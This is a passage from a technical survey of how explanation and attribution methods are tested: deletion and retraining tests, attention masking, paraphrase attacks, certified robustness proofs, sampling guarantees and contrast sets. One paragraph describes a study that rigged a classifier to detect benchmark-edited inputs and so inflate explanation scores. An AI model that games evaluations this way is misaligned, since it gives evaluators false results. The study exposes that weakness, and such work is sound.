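There is good evidence that the second cause is common. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels while leaving most of each image's content visible. In their examples, these edits changed the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer. In other examples, where the pixels were chosen using an attribution, the edited photographs were classified as a jigsaw puzzle or a fountain.

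Software can also easily recognize edited texts, which leaves the scores open to manipulation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds code to a text classifier to detect the edited texts used in the test and handle them differently. Because comprehensiveness depends on the classifier's output for edited texts, this raised the comprehensiveness of completely random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trials. The classifier's accuracy on the original texts stayed the same.

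People rarely want an explanation of why a classifier fails on photographs full of black squares, even if an attribution that predicts those failures is arguably accurate in that neighborhood. Researchers have proposed several repairs, each of which changes the neighborhood or the model.

### Retraining the model

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked features from the images, retraining the model on the edited images, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The edited images are then no longer out-of-distribution, because the new model has learned from images like them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings under this test.

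If the tester retrains the model after removing features, the test no longer examines the model that the attribution explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes buses by their wheels, and an attribution correctly highlights them. If the tester removes the wheels from the images and retrains, the new classifier can learn to use the windows and lose no accuracy, and the correct attribution will score poorly. Retraining measures whether the highlighted features contain information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends more on the data than on the original model.

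Another flaw, found in later work, is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If an attribution outlines a bird and the tester blacks out that area, a retrained model can recognize the silhouette. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to ROAD, a test that keeps the original model and fills the gap with estimated values. The paper's own test generates a new version of the input without the cited content and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen items. This control takes little compute and can separate the effect of the cited content from the effect of deleting anything at all. It works less well if the cited items differ from the random ones in size or position, because removing them may then be more disruptive for reasons unrelated to their content.

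### Masking attention in a breast MRI classifier

Transformers allow a different repair. Because patches exchange information through attention, a tester can leave a patch out of the computation by blocking attention to it. The patch needs no replacement, so the neighborhood consists of incomplete images instead of images with foreign content.

Poolpol and colleagues compared this with ordinary replacements in September 2026. Their classifier sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and they tested its explanations on 116 scans. The black and white replacements were far outside the scans' intensity range. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for the two leading attribution methods and a random ranking.

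| Edit | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| The scan's lowest intensity | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that which of the two leading methods does better depends on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black, Grad-CAM leads with white and with the lowest intensity, and they tie under attention masking. But the differences are at most 0.01, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row, so chance could account for the changes in order.

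The last column shows that with black patches, even a random ranking scores about as well as the leaders. Its area of 0.355 is close to one third, the average for a three-class model that ignores the scan, so black patches may disable the classifier wherever they are placed. The choice of edit also changes how weaker methods compare with random. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scores 0.358 with black patches, no better than random. Under attention masking it scores 0.417 against 0.512 for random, and the intervals don't overlap.

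A test that scores attributions about the same as random rankings is of little use, so this result is a strong argument against black patches for this classifier. It is a weaker argument for attention masking in particular, because a wide gap between attributions and random rankings is desirable only if the attributions are better than random, which is what the test was meant to measure. The classifier was also trained on complete scans, so a scan with half its patches missing may be unlike its training data too. The study covers only one model, with an accuracy of 57%.

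### Generated replacements

A tester can also fill the deleted area with realistic content from an image generator. Cohen and colleagues remove between 10% and 50% of the image, starting with the patches that the attribution ranks highest, and have Stable Diffusion fill the space with the class that the classifier ranked second. They credit the attribution only if the prediction changes to that class. They weight this credit by how much the attribution method's map of the new image highlights the filled area or areas that were already evidence for the second class.

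With three older types of image classifier, SmoothGrad ranked first under deleting, blurring and averaging, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked higher with the generated replacements. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad had benefited from strange inputs, because its maps scatter importance over the whole image. But Stable Diffusion has trouble filling scattered pixels, which is why they work with patches, so SmoothGrad may also have ranked lower because its regions are hard to fill. They report that their rankings agree better with people's preferences, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

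The generated neighborhood also supports a different claim from deletion, which tests whether the prediction depends on the cited region. Painting a cat over the region tests whether it is a good place to put evidence for a cat. A large enough cat could change the prediction even if the model had never used that part of the image.

A generator that continues the surrounding scene avoids adding a rival class but can restore the evidence that the tester removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a faithful attribution highlights the snow and the tester removes it, the generator paints more snow, the score stays high, and the attribution fails the test. If the tester removes the dog instead, the generator fills the space with more snow, which adds to the evidence that the classifier uses. More realistic filling may therefore preserve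 more of the correlations that the explanation is about.

### Controlling how much of the text is kept

With language models, testers can also control how much of the input the edits remove. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined an existing pair of "soft" tests for models that generate text one token at a time. These tests use attribution scores as probabilities for keeping or removing each word, rather than deleting a fixed set of top-ranked words. They remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. The sufficiency version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and measures how much closer the model's output stays to the original than it does when every word is removed. The comprehensiveness version removes each word with that same probability.

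In the soft sufficiency test, an attribution's scores therefore determine which edited inputs it is tested on, and an attribution that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. On movie reviews with the model Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random attributions also did better on sufficiency, scoring 0.132 compared with 0.032 to 0.089 for the six methods.

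Huang and Chan correct for this by raising an attribution's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average to a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70% without changing how the words rank. The tester repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and measures the area under the resulting curve. The correction changes how often each edit occurs, but not which edits are possible.

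After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B. But on Llama, three methods, including the model's own attention weights, still had lower average comprehensiveness than random scores. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average at 0.919, but it leads only because of one of the five datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while on the other four datasets they are below 1. Across those four, a method called Value Zeroing has the highest average at 0.568, and Grad-ELLM averages 0.550.

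A comprehensiveness score above 1 means removing some of the words moved the output further than removing all of them. Lost information doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that partly zeroed texts are out of distribution. Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may differ from natural text even when the amount removed is controlled.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests, removing 5% of the words at a time. On both sets of movie reviews with Llama, Value Zeroing beat Grad-ELLM in ordinary deletion but lost to it in the corrected soft test. The different edits may not explain the whole reversal, because ordinary deletion counted how often the predicted label flipped, while the soft test measured shifts in the model's probabilities. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker results to its dense scores, which give many words nearly equal importance. A little noise can then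 reorder the words, and ordinary deletion depends entirely on their order.

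## Rewording that keeps the meaning, from random paraphrases to guarantees

A tester expects the model's output to change after deleting the words that an explanation cites. If the tester instead rewords the input without changing its meaning, something about the model's response should stay the same, and the tester has to decide what that is before making the edits.

### What should survive a rewording

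After rewording an input, a tester could require that the model's answer stay the same, that the explanation stay the same, or that the explanation still fit the answer. The earlier toy classifier, which labels an input negative if it contains "not" or "dreadful", shows how these requirements differ.

| Text | Output | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|
| "nowhere near as dreadful as expected" | negative | "dreadful" |
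| "not nearly as bad as expected" | negative | "not" |
| "better than feared" | positive | none |

The top two texts mean the same thing and get the same label, but a correct explanation has to change between them because it must cite "dreadful" for one and "not" for the other. A self-explanation such as "negative because the writer had expected something bad" would fit both texts without changing a word, but it would be wrong about both.

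A changed explanation can therefore mean that the explanation method is unstable or that the reason for the model's output changed. To find out which, the tester can check each explanation against the model's behavior on the text it explains. Replacing "dreadful" with "bad" in the top text turns the output positive, and so does replacing "not nearly" with "nowhere near" in the text below it. Both explanations correctly describe the model's behavior, even though they differ.

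Researchers often skip this check because they rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg called the prediction assumption. As Herrewijnen and colleagues word it, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that were true, a new explanation for an unchanged answer would have to be unfaithful. The toy classifier violates the assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for language models, because two prompts that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for the model.

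Self-explanations vary with the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask language models whether two database records describe the same thing. Explanations of the same prediction often disagreed between styles. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four models rate how aversive a task was before and after they used a tool that added text to the conversation but did not change the state of the task. The average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Opus 4.5, from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 4.52 to 3.14 for Grok 4 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1.

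The paper is too quick to treat these falls as evidence that the reports are unfaithful, because the tool changed the text the models were processing and may have changed their internal state too. The tool also added content, so the experiment is not quite a paraphrase test.

A test of an explanation typically edits the input or the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer responds as the explanation implies. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) finds that more than half of the edits in existing datasets are weak. An edit can change a text's meaning considerably without interfering with the reasoning behind the answer. If the answer then stays the same, the test counts this against the model, even though the explanation may be accurate. The paper therefore separates responsive self-consistency, where the answer changes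 when it should, from robust self-consistency, where it stays the same when it should. On edits to the input, models often scored high on responsive self-consistency and low on robust self-consistency.

### Sampling, searching and proving

A list of the replacements allowed for each word defines a region of possible rewordings. Drawing rewordings at random gives an estimate of how often a claim holds in that region. Searching for the worst rewording can find one for which the claim fails, and certification proves that the claim holds for every rewording in the region. The sampling estimate depends on how often each rewording occurs, while search and certification depend only on which rewordings the region contains.

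Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied search and proof to the same region. Their networks label movie reviews as positive or negative. Each word may become one of its eight nearest neighbors in a space of word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, as long as a language model does not find the result much less likely than the original. The median review has 10³¹ possible rewordings, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof works with ranges of numbers instead:

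1. For each word, collect the vectors of all its allowed replacements, and note the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's next layer could take for any inputs in those boxes. For a weighted sum, the highest value combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights.
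3. Repeat this for every layer up to the output.
4. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, it wins for every combination of replacements.

The proof can fail even when every rewording is safe. Suppose a word and its two replacements have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and the network outputs "positive" when 2a − b is above zero, where a and b are the two coordinates. The three words score 1, 1 and 4, so all are positive. But the box runs from 1 to 3 in both coordinates, and its corner at (1, 3) scores −1, which prevents the proof even though no word lies there.

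Jia and colleagues therefore also trained networks to make the bound as favorable as possible. The table gives the accuracy of their convolutional network, which processes a text through small sliding windows.

| Training | Unedited reviews | After searching for the worst rewording | Proved for all rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Training on the bound | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

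The true accuracy under the worst rewording lies between the last two columns, because the search can miss failures and the proof can fail on texts where no rewording causes one. For the specially trained network, the values in these columns are close, but ordinary accuracy is eight points lower. Training with four random rewordings added per review helped much less. It raised accuracy under search only to 35.2%, and the proof covered 0.3% of reviews. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

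The region has to be centered on the original text. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbors, those neighbors to their own neighbors, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Because a series of small swaps can therefore reverse the meaning of a text, they allow each word to be swapped only once, for a neighbor of the original word.

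### Searching for rewordings that change the attribution

A search can also look for rewordings that change the explanation while the answer stays the same. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, did this for LIME. Their search replaces words one at a time, each time choosing the replacement that most alters LIME's ranking of the words. It works under four constraints:

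- The predicted label stays the same.
- At most 10% of the words change, or three words in a short text.
- Each replacement has the same part of speech as the original word and a similar vector.
- The words that LIME ranked highest stay in the text.

In one example, a classifier diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description of symptoms. The search changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh.

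LIME deletes words at random, so its ranking can change even if nobody edits the text. Burger and colleagues therefore measured this variation too. The table shows how many of the top-ranked words stayed at the top for a DistilBERT classifier.

| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | No edit | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 230 tokens | 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
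| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Tweets | 11 tokens | 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

On the movie reviews, the search displaced only eight percentage points more of LIME's top words than rerunning LIME on the same text did. The words that moved did move further, with an average change in rank of 4.9 places without edits, 5.9 with random swaps and 10.4 with searched swaps. On tweets, random swaps displaced about as many top words as the search did, but they also changed the meaning more, according to an automatic similarity score.

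An earlier attack, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), also changed LIME's explanations with word swaps. Burger and colleagues argue that it greatly overstated the instability because it gave LIME only 500 random deletions per text instead of the default 5,000. It also allowed swaps of the top-ranked words, which naturally changes the explanation.

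Some of the changes in an explanation that a search finds may be correct. In one tweet from a hate-speech dataset, Burger and colleagues' search replaced "think" with "thinking", a word the tweet already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so after the swap it measured the effect of removing two words instead of one. Even a perfectly reliable method should then rank "thinking" higher.

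Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, attacked explanations from gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, none of which involve random sampling. On five datasets, word swaps chosen by search lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions more than random swaps did. In a news item about Romania offering the American military a base, a few swaps reduced the correlation for Integrated Gradients to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in its label fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced it to 0.18.

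Ivankay and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that the attributions lack faithfulness, because they compare the two attributions with each other, not with the model's behavior on each text. A network's gradient can differ greatly between two inputs with the same label, so two different attributions could both be faithful. Burger and colleagues also don't compare the attributions with the model's behavior. Both studies do show that a user can't assume an attribution for one wording applies to another, which matters to anyone who treats it as an explanation of how the model handles a certain kind of text.

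The type of edit also matters here. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) found Integrated Gradients largely robust when its attack deleted the least important words. Misspellings changed the attributions more than these deletions did, and synonyms changed them slightly less than misspellings.

### How strict the similarity constraints are

These attacks count against an explanation method only if the swaps keep the meaning, and many swaps don't. In Ivankay and colleagues' example, the attack changed Donald Rumsfeld's name in a news item to "clinton". In their list of the most common swaps for news texts, "reuters" becomes "goldman", "new" becomes "nouvelle" and "oil" becomes "tar".

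Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested how often such swaps keep the meaning. They studied two searches, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that try to change a model's label rather than its explanation. One rewording changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved, where 4 out of 5 meant "agree". TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

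Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgments and added a grammar check, which cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Differences in constraints had also distorted the comparison between the two searches. GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often than TextFooler's under the same constraints, although TextFooler's published success rate was higher.

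These figures concern attacks on labels, so they don't show how many attacks on explanations would survive stricter constraints. But Burger and colleagues choose replacements much as TextFooler does, and they acknowledge that this can lower the quality of the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) found that people would reject a significant share of the texts produced by leading attacks, either because the intended label no longer fits or because the text looks computer-altered. The problem also affects the proofs by Jia and colleagues, who took their lists of replacements from GeneticAttack and tightened them somewhat. The set of rewordings their proofs cover probably includes some that a person would not accept, so a network that fails on that set may still handle every real paraphrase correctly.

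The tester must also decide how different two explanations have to be for the attack to count as a success. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack on LIME with nine measures of similarity between ranked lists. The success rate on symptom descriptions depended almost entirely on the measure when success meant pushing similarity below 50%.

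| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Whether each place in the list holds the same word | 100% |
| Jaccard index | Which words the two lists share | 98% |
| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.9 | Shared words, with more weight near the top | 8% |
| Weighted Jaccard index | Shared words, weighted by importance | 2% |

Kendall's tau is so sensitive that LIME's own randomness can make an attack count as successful. Most measures also treat a synonym as an unrelated word. If an attack changes "vomit" to "puked" and LIME then cites "puked", these measures count one feature as lost and another as gained, although a doctor would read the two explanations the same way. Burger, Walter and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

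*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) avoids a fixed similarity threshold by measuring the change in the attribution relative to how noticeable the change in the text is. An obvious edit therefore counts for less than a subtle one that changes the attribution by the same amount. This is an improvement, but the result still depends on how the tester measures noticeability.

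### The smallest set of words that fixes the answer

A search can show that an explanation fails, but finding no failure doesn't show that the explanation holds. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) look for a rationale that they can prove is sufficient under every allowed change to the other words.

Let x be the list of word vectors for a text t, and M(x) the network's label. Let B_E(t) be the set of all inputs that keep the words in E fixed and move every other word somewhere within its own region. Then E is a robust explanation if

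M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t).

The whole text always satisfies this definition, because nothing is left to change. La Malfa and colleagues therefore look for the robust explanation with the lowest cost, which by default means the fewest words. They use two kinds of region for each free word:

- **The ball** contains every vector within a distance ε of the word's own vector.
- **The nearest-neighbor box** is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of the k most similar words. It resembles the boxes that Jia and colleagues use.

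One of their two algorithms finds the smallest explanation by collecting counterexamples:

1. Start with an empty explanation, so that every word is free.
2. Run a verification program, which either proves that no allowed change to the free words alters the label or returns a change that does. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise, record which words the counterexample changed. At least one of them must be in the explanation.
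4. Choose the smallest set of words that includes at least one word from every such record, and return to step 2.

The size of the region determines the size of the explanation. The smallest robust explanation is empty if the region is so small that no rewording in it changes the label, and it is the entire text if the region is large enough. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation already includes all ten words at a ball radius of 0.1.

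Adding words to a robust explanation always leaves it robust, because fewer words can change. So if only the whole review is robust, letting any single word change must break the guarantee. For example, moving the vector for "of" by at most 0.1 can change the label, even with the other nine words fixed. It seems unlikely that replacing "of" with any actual word would do this.

With suitable regions, the explanations can be informative. One network labeled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and La Malfa and colleagues used its robust explanation to trace the mistake to "not", which the network had failed to combine with "dreadful". They also use the method to detect bias. If no robust explanation exists without a director's or actor's name, changing only the names, within the allowed region, can alter the label. This result also depends on the region. They report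 bias for one review with boxes built from 27 neighbors per word, and for another with boxes built from 375, which allow the names to change far more.

### Anchors under a worst-case test

The anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues also have to be sufficient, but only on average. An anchor's precision is the share of edited texts in which it preserves the label. Its coverage is the probability that a randomly edited text still contains the anchor's words, so shorter anchors tend to have higher coverage. A robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 for any distribution of edits inside its region.

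La Malfa and colleagues generated anchors in the standard way, with a language model proposing the replacements, and then checked whether the anchors were robust. They used boxes built from 15 neighbors per word for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones. The texts came from the SST movie-review collection and from Twitter.

| Network | Texts | Average sampled precision | Anchors that are robust |
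|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

An anchor with a precision of 0.996 can still have billions of counterexamples. Suppose it leaves ten words free, and each can stay as it is or become one of 15 alternatives. That allows 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, texts. If the label changes in 0.4% of them, about 4.4 billion are counterexamples. A tester who draws 1,000 of these texts at random will see about four failures and can reasonably report that the anchor nearly always works, but even one failure makes it non-robust.

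Replacing an average with a worst case explains only part of the drop from 0.996 to 12.5%, because the language model's replacements and the boxes are also different neighborhoods. La Malfa and colleagues expected the boxes to be the easier test, because they are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can produce. But a language model proposes words that suit the context, and a word's nearest neighbors may not. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, which sampling never produces. The samples were also small, with 40 texts per dataset, so 12.5% is five texts.

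La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that anchors were never meant to provide such guarantees. High precision is enough for predicting labels on ordinary text, but not for a user who worries that a writer will deliberately look for a failure. For that user, La Malfa and colleagues can add to an anchor the fewest words needed to make it robust.

### Vectors that match no sentence

The main objection to proofs of this kind is that a region may contain infinitely many vectors but hardly any sentences besides the original. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*. It arises because most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, even though every sentence has a vector. Images largely avoid this problem because a small change to an image's pixels gives another image.

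Because of this gap, a counterexample found by a verification program may be a vector that no text could produce, like the corner at (1, 3) in the example above. But a claim the program proves for the whole region also holds for every sentence inside it. So for the fully connected network on SST, at least 12.5% of anchors, and possibly many more, hold under all real word swaps within La Malfa and colleagues' boxes. This also partly answers Ivankay and colleagues' objection that an attacker can change only words, not vectors. A proof for the nearest-neighbor box covers an attacker who swaps words for their k nearest neighbors. The objection is stronger for the ball, because a small ball may not contain any alternative word.

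Casadio and colleagues show that shrinking the ball makes a claim easier to prove but less useful. They measure usefulness by generating rewordings of known sentences and counting how many fall inside the verified regions. As the balls shrink, more of them can be verified, but fewer rewordings fall inside. Trivial explanations that fit a tiny neighborhood have the same problem.

To solve this, they generate rewordings of a sentence, compute a vector for each, and use as the region a box that encloses all the vectors, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. In their experiments, such regions were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new rewordings. Part of the improvement came from the regions' better size, and part from their shape.

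Building regions from sentences narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the box still contains vectors between and around the sentences. It also relies on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. One of Casadio and colleagues' examples is a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human. They asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the vector for that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a question about being human. The proof also covers only the network that classifies the vectors. If the program that computes the vectors places two unrelated sentences close together, the guarantee applies to both.

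### Guarantees from random samples

A tester can also give up certainty and prove a statement about how often the prediction stays the same, using only inputs the tester can produce. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this for a different kind of edit in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They keep the features that an attribution ranks highest, mask the rest, and then reveal up to r of the masked features. An explanation has hard stability if no such addition changes the prediction. Its stability rate is the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

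In one example, an explanation cites parts of a photograph that are enough for a classifier to recognize a sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef. The explanation is therefore not hard-stable at a radius of 3, but its stability rate at that radius may still be high if few combinations of patches change the prediction.

To estimate the rate to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to draw

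N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For an error of one percentage point and a 5% risk, this is 18,445. If the tester only wants to rule out a failure rate above ε, then ln δ / ln(1 − ε) draws without a failure are sufficient, or 299 for the same ε and δ. Neither number depends on the size of the model or the number of possible edits, and the same formulas apply to rewordings if the tester can draw them at random from a fixed distribution.

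Such a guarantee is much weaker than a proof. Among the 1.1 trillion texts in the anchor example, a failure rate of 1% allows 11 billion counterexamples. A tester would need about 3.3 trillion random draws to rule out even a single counterexample with 95% confidence, three times as many as needed to check every text once.

The guarantee also depends on the probability the tester assigns to each edit. Jin and colleagues draw every allowed addition with equal probability. Their images have 196 patches, and an explanation cites 49 of them, which leaves 147 to reveal. At a radius of 2, there are 10,731 ways to add exactly two patches and 148 ways to add one or none, so 98.6% of the draws add two. A stability rate "up to" a radius therefore reflects almost entirely additions of the maximum size.

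The experiments used ResNet and vision-transformer image classifiers and RoBERTa, a language model with more than 100 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify tweets. On images, LIME and Shapley values had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all did better than random explanations. On tweets, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

An older method for proving hard stability averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input, which limits how quickly the average can change. But the proof applies to the averaged model, not the original. If each feature has a one-in-four chance of staying visible, the proof covers a radius of at most 2, and the averaging lowers the model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues' method doesn't need averaging, although a little can make explanations more stable while slightly lowering accuracy.

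### Proofs for larger networks

Exact proofs become very slow as networks and regions grow. When La Malfa and colleagues increased the ball radius from 0.01 to 0.1, the typical running time of their faster algorithm rose from about 8 seconds to about 42 minutes. Their largest networks had fewer than 20,000 parameters, represented each word by five numbers, and read at most 100 words.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by accepting approximate bounds and freeing many features at once. A tester can't check each feature alone and then free all those that seem irrelevant. In the toy classifier, replacing either "not" or "dreadful" alone leaves "not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, but replacing both makes it positive.

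FAME avoids this mistake by adding up worst-case effects. For each rival label, it computes an upper limit on how far the rival's score could exceed that of the predicted label. The limit is a starting value for the original input plus the most each freed feature could add. If the limit is zero or less for every rival, the whole group is safe to free. Suppose there is one rival, the starting value is −3, and three features could add at most 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Freeing the first two gives a limit of −0.5, which is safe. Freeing all three gives 2, so the third has to stay in the explanation for now. FAME then recomputes the limits for a narrower set of edits, which may allow it to free more features.

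Because the limits are cautious, the explanation may be longer than necessary, but its guarantee applies to the real network. Boumazouza and colleagues also estimate how far it is from the shortest possible explanation by searching for changes that show a remaining feature is needed. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than the leading earlier method. They also report the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet that classifies small color photographs from CIFAR-10. This is a large step up from La Malfa and colleagues' networks, but the result is for images, where the embedding gap hardly arises.

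Researchers are also seeking such guarantees for circuits. For explanations of text, the proofs by La Malfa and colleagues cover networks thousands of times smaller than RoBERTa, which is itself small by current standards. Sampling requires only the model's outputs, so it works for a language model of any size if the user can accept a known rate of failure.

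## Small edits that change the meaning

A tester who paraphrases an input expects the model's answer to stay the same. But a small edit can also change the meaning, such as replacing "before" with "after" in a sentence about two events. The correct answer then changes, but the model's answer may not. Whether an unchanged answer counts against the model or against an explanation of it depends on who decides what answer to expect after the edit.

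### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) aims to expose mistakes that ordinary test data doesn't reveal. In the SNLI dataset, for example, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can do well by treating "cat" as evidence against implication. Test examples from the same source won't expose this shortcut.

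A contrast set consists of edited versions of one test example. Ideally, the experts who made the dataset also write the edits:

1. They list the abilities the dataset should test, such as counting or putting events in order.
2. They choose a test example and make a small edit that targets one of these abilities and usually changes the correct answer.
3. They label the edited version.

People make these edits without checking how a model responds, because the set would otherwise reflect that model's peculiarities. In one set, a sentence correctly describes two chow dogs in a photograph, and changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes it false. Most edits took one to three minutes to make.

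Formally, the local decision boundary around an input x is

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label for x′, d is a distance, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Despite its name, this is a labeled region and not a line. A contrast set is any sample from it. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

Gardner and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which edits belong to the neighborhood, so experts judge which edits are small and choose which ones to write. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, one model scored 47.3 out of 100 on examples where the experts had reordered events and 67.5 on examples where they had added a reasoning step. Its overall score of 54.2 therefore depends on how many edits of each kind the experts wrote.

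| Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Grammar (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not much harder for people.

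Low consistency doesn't always show more than low accuracy. With about two edits per set in NLVR2, a model with unrelated errors would get 76% × 61% × 61%, or about 29%, of the sets entirely right, close to the actual 30%. The grammar result shows more, because unrelated errors would give 65% × 46%, or about 30%, but the parser got only 17%. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it has a fixed preference for attaching "with" to either "demanded" or "talks" in "demanded talks with", whatever comes next. Such a parser tends to get one version right and the other wrong.

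These scores are out of date because the models are from 2020 or earlier, but newer models have shown similar weaknesses on related tests. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different correct answers. The best of the 11 models it tested solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the standard solution to the original puzzle. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations for only 86.6% of them. The older o4-mini was consistent for 96.9%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that when a math problem had an impossible premise, four models from 2024 and 2025 often calculated an answer instead of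 pointing out the flaw. None of these tests uses expert contrast sets, and stronger models have since appeared.

Gardner and colleagues also advised against automating the edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer must already be able to do the task. Language models have made automation more practical. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini wrote 3,000 edits to SNLI examples, and people reviewed a tenth of them.

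### The task's boundary and the model's boundary

Gardner and colleagues specify that they mean the true decision boundary, not the model's. An explanation describes the model's boundary, which can differ from the true one.

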